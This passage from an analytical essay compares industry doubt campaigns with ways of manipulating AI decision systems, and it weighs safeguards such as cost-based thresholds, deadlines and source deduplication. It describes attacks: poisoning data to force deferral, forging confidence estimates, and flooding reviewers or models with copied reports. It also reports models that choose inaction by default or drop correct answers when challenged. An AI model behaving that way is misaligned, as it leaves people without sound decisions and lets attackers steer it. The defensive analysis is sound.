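Language models may also be more averse to ambiguity than people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a bet with known even odds and a bet on an urn with unknown odds. Most chose the known odds almost every time, far more consistently than Berger and Bosetti's conference participants or people in general. If this preference carries over to real decisions, an attacker could sway such a model by making one option's odds look unknown, without changing the model's best estimate of them. This is a guess, because the study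 tested mostly small models betting on urns.

### Asking the system to wait

The CFC industry could ask for more time because officials always had the option of doing nothing. Language models seem to lean towards doing nothing even when nobody asks them to.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on moral dilemmas. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered the same 13 dilemmas as 285 Americans, including whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to expose wrongdoing at work. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the Americans did. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

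The second study found the same two biases with rewritten dilemmas, and the third found them with everyday disputes from Reddit. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 showed neither bias before its chatbot training and both afterward. Developers may therefore have created these biases by training models to behave in ways that users approve of.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is now in agony, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version the friend will act only if the driver asks, and in the second the friend will act unless the driver objects. A model that advises the driver to do nothing in both versions leaves the deer alive in one and dead in the other, so it is choosing inaction for its own sake. Someone following the inertia rule, which protects whatever the status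 quo is, could give the same advice.

In the main test of eight models, the share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In a supplementary test, the share was 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.9% for Grok 4.3. Some models also had the opposite bias. Grok 4.3 chose to intervene both times in 14.7% of pairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 22.7%.

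Lee and colleagues selected these dilemmas because AI personas representing different schools of moral philosophy gave opposite answers to them. On average, the eight models chose inaction both times in about 30% of these pairs, compared with about 12% of the pairs that had not met this test. Nobody told the models that the personas disagreed, so the result shows that models choose inaction more often on hard questions, but not that reports of disagreement make them do so.

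The average share also depended on how a model deliberated. Reasoning step by step before answering cut it from 30% to 14%, while giving a tentative answer, making the best case against it and then answering again raised the share to 40%. A fair-sounding request to consider the other side once more could therefore push a model towards doing nothing, though Lee and colleagues did not test such a request from someone with an interest in the outcome.

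A second weakness of deferring is that somebody has to handle the deferred cases. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Lorenz and colleagues, who showed that an outsider who corrupts a system's training data can make it pass many more cases to its fallback, increasing the need for expensive human help. Research on this is fairly new. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes itself as the first study of how systems that pass cases to experts withstand deliberate interference.

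The ozone companies' main tactic was to promise that an answer would come soon, and this tactic seems to be untested on software. An experimenter could repeatedly tell an agent that decisive data will arrive tomorrow and count how many days it waits. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports a study in which AI agents reacted much more strongly than people did to small changes in how options were presented. That gives some reason to expect that a well-worded promise would make an agent wait longer.

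### Using up the system's time

Operators limit how long a model may work on each case because computing time costs money, and this limit can affect how the model responds to a challenge. Laban and colleagues showed in 2023 that challenges such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" often make models drop correct answers. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, challenged them with those words, and varied how much a model could write before giving its final answer.

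With a limit of 96 tokens (words or parts of words), the model Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers after the challenge and gave up 8.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell slightly, which chance could explain. With the same challenge and a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and gave up 13.6% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With enough room to work through the question, the model could use the challenge to check its answer.

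Other researchers have found less benefit from such challenges. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in conversational question answering, challenges without content made models abandon correct answers and did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Perhaps extra room helps only when the model has something to work out, and not when it has to recall a fact. The damage also varies by model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a challenge without content overturned 10.7% of the answers that Mistral 7B demonstrably knew and 38.6% of those that Llama 3.1 8B knew.

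None of these experiments had an attacker use up a model's reasoning limit, so the similarity to flooding is inferred from two findings: models with little room to reason handle challenges worse, and padding can affect them directly. *From Evidence to Belief* reports that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence by most of the measures it used. Harmless filler might be enough to stop a system that acts only when it is confident.

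The people who review uncertain cases are probably easier to overwhelm than the software. Suppose a bank's clerks can review 200 uncertain transfers a day and normally receive 150. If fraudsters send another 250 a day that look slightly suspicious, the queue grows by 200 a day, and after five days the clerks are five days behind. The fraudsters can thus force the bank to hold up honest customers' money, hire more clerks, or let transfers through unchecked, without making any particular transfer look innocent.

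### Where the comparison breaks down

Software can read in minutes the 1,521 pages that four tobacco companies sent the British government, which removes the problem the officials had. But checking an objection still takes more work than writing one, and language models have made the writing easier too. If the attacker's work shrinks as fast as the reader's, flooding the reader with objections works about as well as before, with far more text.

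Identical copies of a safety filter share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a text that makes one copy refuse everything can use it on every copy. National governments differ in their officials and politics, which is why Australia had already passed its plain cigarette packaging law when the tobacco industry stalled Britain's. However, the filter's operator can repair every copy at once after discovering the problem, which no one could do for the world's regulators.

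Consulting several models instead of one helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), groups of AI models sometimes agreed on the wrong answer to a medical question. When the researchers had the models search for evidence against their shared answer, they abandoned wrong answers 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones only 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. It is therefore harder to design a system that simply ignores dissent, because contrary evidence is useful when sought in good faith.

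An attacker can also try out a thousand arguments on a downloaded model without anyone at the target seeing the ones that fail. Cigarette companies could not rehearse this way against the Department of Health. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 works is more than 99%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues found the same effect of access when they had a separate model check the first one's confidence. The checker stayed reliable when the attacker had no access to it, became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and failed as completely as the original confidence scores when the attacker had full access.

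The historical campaigns lasted for decades and targeted institutions that had their own political reasons to delay. A fraud filter has no such reasons, so if it lets a transfer through after receiving misleading paperwork, the paperwork is enough to explain why. But the people who choose the filter's threshold and default do have interests, and a company that wants a weaker filter may find it easier to persuade them than to deceive the software.

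Most of the experiments also lasted for one question or one short conversation. If a system keeps no memory between cases, an attacker has to repeat the work for each one, whereas Kehoe's reassurances about leaded petrol shaped what officials believed for forty years. Text that enters a model's training could have a longer effect, but the tests of the Pravda network do not show whether that has happened.

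Experiments on software can measure how much difference doubt makes on its own, which history cannot show. A researcher can give misleading documents to one of two identical copies of a system and count how many more harmful cases that copy lets through than the other.

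## Safeguards against manufactured doubt and what they cost

By changing how they weigh evidence and what they do while they wait, decision-makers can resist a doubt campaign without knowing who is behind it. Each change has a drawback. For example, an agency that acts on weaker evidence is easier to frighten into restricting a harmless product.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of both errors

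When a manufacturer demands near-certain proof, an agency can answer with a threshold based on the loss from each kind of mistake. In the running example, restricting the product carries a loss of 10 and the harm a loss of 100, so the agency should restrict it once the probability of harm exceeds 0.1. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on leaded petrol allows this reasoning. If the agency publishes both losses before the contested studies arrive, a manufacturer that wants a stricter standard of proof has to argue openly that restriction causes a greater loss or that the harm matters less.

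The same calculation works for software. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) consider an AI agent that can act on its own prediction or ask a person. The agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent needs at least a 75% chance of being right.

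Researchers gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loans, Wikipedia comments and films, and measured the accuracy at which each model was as likely to ask as to act. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and neither a model's size nor its design predicted it. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as asking barely improved its choices, from 62.0% correct to 63.9%. Also letting it reason at length raised the figure to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even on the film decisions, which were not in the training.

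In these experiments, each case came with an honest estimate of how accurate a prediction would be. Without it, the retrained model made up its own estimate and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. An attacker who could forge the estimate could therefore steer the decision, and the experiments do not show how well the model would resist.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for when a junior model should hand a longer task to a senior one. It should do so when its chance of success falls below s − h/L + r/L, where s is the senior model's chance of success, h is the cost of handing over, r is the cost of finishing the remaining work and L is the loss from failure. The rule assumes the junior model's confidence is accurate, so an attacker who inflates that confidence can stop the model from asking for help.

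Someone also has to decide which costs to count when setting a threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a cost-based threshold to content moderation and estimates the cost of a missed error from the business a platform loses when customers leave. That estimate would leave out harm to people who are not customers or who stay anyway, and a cost-based threshold protects the public only if its costs include harm to the public.

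### The reverse attack: invented alarms

An agency that restricts at a credence of 0.1 is vulnerable to false alarms. The table shows how strong misleading evidence must be to reverse its decision, compared with that of an agency that waits for 0.95.

| Starting credence in harm | Agency with a threshold of 0.1 | Agency with a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Allows; alarm of 5.4 to 1 makes it restrict | Allows; alarm of 931 to 1 makes it restrict |
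| 0.5 | Restricts; doubt of 9 to 1 makes it allow | Allows; alarm of 19 to 1 makes it restrict |
| 0.97 | Restricts; doubt of 291 to 1 makes it allow | Restricts; doubt of 1.7 to 1 makes it allow |

Suppose a company wants a rival's harmless product off the market. In the earlier example, a small study gave a clean result 86% of the time for a harmless product and 50% of the time for a harmful one, so an alarming result is about 3.6 times (0.50/0.14) as likely if the product is harmful. Two alarming results would raise the first agency's credence that the product is harmful from 0.02 to above its threshold for restricting it. The company could expect to get two by running about 14 studies and hiding the rest. Stopping the same agency from restricting a harmful product would take five clean results if its credence were 0.5 and eleven if it were 0.97. Getting five would take about 10 studies,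 and getting eleven about 22.

A successful false alarm still does less damage than successful doubt. Needlessly restricting a product when the right credence that it is harmful is 0.02 loses 8, while wrongly allowing it when the right credence is 0.97 loses 87, so it would take eleven needless restrictions to match one wrong approval. But most products are harmless, so someone raising false alarms has far more products to target.

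False alarms that led to regulation seem to have been rare. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume on early warnings, its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution, and Hansen and Tickner report that no suitable ones emerged. However, few regulators have acted at a credence as low as 0.1, so the record doesn't show how often invented alarms would lead such a regulator to act.

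American drug regulation better shows what happens when companies can profit from raising alarm. A generic medicine can't be sold until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the maker of the original drug gains from every month that concerns about the generic delay its approval. Anyone can petition the FDA to delay an approval. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA resolved 124 such petitions in the fiscal years 2008 to 2013. It denied 83, granted 8 and granted 31 in part, and petitioners withdrew the other 2. But the FDA also judged at least seven delays necessary to protect public health, so ignoring everyone with something to gain would have been dangerous.

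### Putting a time limit on waiting

Congress responded to the petitions by requiring the FDA to give its final answer within 150 days. A correction in the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* states that petitions delayed no applications in fiscal 2017. The agency complains that it meets the deadline "at the expense of completing the other work of the Agency" (RAPS, 2016).

A time limit also caps the damage from exaggerated promises that an answer is close, even if nobody detects the exaggeration. In the earlier example, an agency that keeps waiting for an answer loses 14.3 on average, while one that sets a one-year limit loses 11.2.

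The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as its date. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites research showing that deadlines speed up American rules by only about 100 days on average. The EPA missed 256 of 338 deadlines (76%) under the Clean Air Act. An agency that misses a deadline can usually be sued, but a court can only order it to decide, not dictate the decision, and the product stays on sale in the meantime.

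A "hammer" provision sets in advance what happens if an agency misses a deadline. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to decide which hazardous wastes companies could pump into deep wells. Under the law's text on govinfo, the US government's official document site, the agency had 45 months to decide on one group of wastes, after which deep-well disposal of any it had not decided on "shall be prohibited". The rules for waste buried on land were less strict. If the EPA missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could still use a landfill, but only one with modern protections and only after certifying that they had no practical alternative. Missing the last deadline, at 66 months, brought a full ban. *EPA Cancels Invitations to Its Own Program* (1994) puts the number of wastes needing treatment standards at roughly 550, under five deadlines.

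A hammer that restricts a product when regulators miss a deadline gives the manufacturer a reason to want quick research, because uncertainty no longer keeps the product on sale. It also rewards anyone who wants a harmless product banned and can keep officials busy until the deadline passes. For food labels, Congress chose a different default in 1990, making the FDA's own proposed rules final if the agency took more than 24 months. Because that default reflects the agency's best judgement so far, either side has less to gain from delaying.

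Deadlines can also lead to hurried decisions. Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that the agency approved many of them right before the date (Harvard News Office, 2008). According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), companies were two to three times as likely to withdraw those drugs later over safety. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA was preparing a rebuttal. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with weaker evidence, in which case the deadline would not be the cause.

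Wu points out that American agencies working to a deadline must defend their rules in court as thoroughly as those without one. Of 103 federal appeals decisions that mentioned deadlines and this kind of review, only two showed signs that the court had allowed for the time pressure. Wu proposes that Congress relax judicial review for agencies that finish on time. Flooding an agency with objections would also become less effective, because officials would have less reason to answer every one, but courts would catch fewer bad rules.

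For a bank's fraud filter, the equivalent is a limit on how long a transfer can wait for a clerk. If transfers that reach the limit always go through, a thief can get one through by flooding the clerks, and if they are always blocked, a vandal can use the same tactic to stop honest payments. It is safer for the filter to allow or block each one, whichever has the lower expected loss by its own estimate.

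Researchers have also tried to protect the step at which software hands a case to an expert. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* tested two kinds of attack, one that disrupts the choice of expert and one that steers cases to an expert the attacker prefers. Its training method, SARD, kept performance consistently high under both. Neither attack sends the experts more cases than they can handle.

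### Counting independent sources

A campaign can make one study or one dissenter look like many. An agency can guard against this by grouping its evidence by origin. The six journal articles about a single Risperdal trial would then take up one line, and so would a dissenter who appears in hundreds of news stories. A second team's reanalysis of the same data deserves some weight because it can expose a dishonest calculation. But it can't show whether the original patients were typical.

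Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) report the most direct test on AI systems in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They found that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They then asked four models to judge claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims after seeing one report and 71% after seeing three identical reports from different outlets, while phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, which left little room for copies to increase the rate.

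A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one story had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accepted 64% of the lies after one report, rejected all of them when it saw three copies with the note. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note, so it was treating the note as a warning rather than counting sources. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, likewise found that obeying an instruction to count each source once did not necessarily bring a model closer to the correct probability.

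Removing the copies before they reached the model worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used software to group the copies, so that the model received one report from each group.

| How the attacker spread the lie | Lies phi4 accepted with the defence |
|---|---|
| Copied one report | 9% |
| Reworded it | 14% |
| Reworded it and added invented details | 34% |

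Without the defence, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67%. The defence reduced the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2.

Requiring two independent sources, with no model judging the claims, was much less reliable. The software recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies it had a 57% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Each missed copy counted as a second source, and the rule let through 57% of the copied lies in a simulation. An attacker can therefore get a lie past the rule by sending more copies.

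The software detects rewording by checking whether a later article adds new names and numbers. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports, but it recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had adapted from a shared source. Metales and colleagues found no defence against outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other. An agency has the same problem when several consultants with the same funder write separate reports.

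Systems that keep their own records can trace each claim back to its origin. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a claim copied through five summaries counts as one source. But the scheme relies on complete records, and two sources with separate origins can still contain the same mistake.

An AI system also has to look for a second source. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false article at the top of the search results, among thousands of accurate ones. The accuracy of GPT-5, a 2025 model, fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though its searches were unlimited. People's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Asking a model to rate its sources may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that this step raised a model's score on a truthfulness test from 85.03 to 85.19, in a small preliminary experiment without planted articles.

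### Discounting for selection

The value of a manufacturer's study that finds no harm depends on what the manufacturer would have presented if the product were harmful. If it would have had such a study to show either way, the study has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change anyone's view of the product's safety, even if the researchers did everything properly.

The Bayes factor gets closer to 1 as the number of studies grows. Suppose a company runs n of the small studies described above and shows officials one clean result if it gets any. Its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.14ⁿ if the product is harmless and 1 − 0.5ⁿ if it is harmful. A rival that runs n studies looking for one alarming result has a chance of 1 − 0.86ⁿ if the product is harmless and 1 − 0.5ⁿ if it is harmful.

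| Studies run | Bayes factor of one clean result, for harmlessness | Bayes factor of one alarming result, for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

If the agency's threshold is 0.95 and its credence is 0.97, one clean study can stop it from acting if that was the only study the company ran, but not if the company ran two. Asking how many studies the company ran would therefore defeat the weakest version of the attack. An alarming result stays informative over a larger number of studies because it is rarer when the product is harmless.

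Companies can refuse to answer or lie, so officials need another way to find out. With trial registration, researchers record a study and the outcome they will judge it by before they see any data. Officials could then assume that an unregistered study from an interested party is one of many that party ran, which gives it a Bayes factor near 1, meaning it should barely change their view. This would penalize honest researchers who ran one good study and did not register it.

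*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) gives an idea of how far registering trials in advance might reduce selective reporting. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered, and 2 (8%) reported such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers could have presented as the main result if they had not registered the trial.

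This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things also changed around 2000. *Preregistration in practice* did not find fewer positive results among preregistered psychology studies, though those studies were larger. Many trials also go unregistered despite the rule. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

Language models seem to be poor at ignoring a worthless source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option questions, along with another predictor's answer and a statement of how often that predictor was right. If the predictor is right 25% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, its answer provides no evidence about which option is correct (a Bayes factor of 1). Both models still moved substantially towards that answer, and did so even when told that the predictor was never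 right. The experiment varied only the stated reliability, so it does not show how the models would respond to someone who adapts to them.

A fraud filter can often avoid cherry-picked evidence by specifying what the customer must submit. It might request the bank statement from a randomly chosen month instead of accepting whichever one the customer offers.

### Checking a random sample

Officials who face 200 objections can check 20 at random. If 40 of the 200 are false, the chance of catching at least one is more than 99%. If only 4 are false, the sample misses all of them about 65% of the time, so a small sample deters frequent false claims better than occasional ones. It deters them only if a failed check has consequences for the source, such as having its remaining claims set aside until it supplies proof.

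The best test of this safeguard is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29% of the ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. For about half of the 473 factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent an independent team to repeat 20% of their readings without warning. In the second year they also linked pay to accuracy.

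Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution. The same auditors reported more honestly at these factories than at others they were auditing at the time, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much the random checks achieved alone. A central fund would also be a good way to pay for safety research, since Kehoe's laboratory depended on money from the companies whose product it studied.

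Penalties work poorly against sources that can easily change their names. A regulator can identify British American Tobacco, but a propagandist can replace a discredited website in an afternoon. An automated system that lowers its trust in a site after a failed check should therefore give new sites little trust at first, although this also makes it slower to accept claims from honest new sites.

### Taking small steps and reviewing them

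Officials who can reverse a decision need less evidence to make it. Grandjean, in *Science for precautionary decision-making*, argues that they should act on incomplete but reliable evidence and treat those decisions as tentative. He wants research to continue after they act, including studies of whether the action worked, though some researchers worry that acting early makes further research pointless. The Montreal Protocol built in expert reviews of this kind.

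Reviews also limit the damage from invented alarms. Suppose a needless restriction costs 1 a year for ten years. If the first annual review shows that the alarm was invented, the loss is 1 instead of 10. But if manufacturers have to spend the full 10 on new equipment at the start, the review can't recover any of it. In that case the agency might begin with a warning label or a limit on the uses that are easiest to replace.

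A review also needs new evidence, and scientists may not produce it unprompted. Grandjean counted articles in 78 journals from 2000 to 2009. Lead, whose dangers were already well known, had 8,926 links to articles. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that the EPA considered most in need of study had 352 links in total, and five of the chemicals had none. An agency that schedules a review should therefore also pay for the studies it will need.

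A small step for a fraud filter could be to hold a transfer for an hour while the bank calls the customer. The operator could review the filter's threshold every few months against the frauds that customers report. But those reports cover only transfers that went through, so nobody learns whether a blocked transfer was honest. To find out, the bank would have to let a small random share of suspicious transfers through and accept that some would be thefts.
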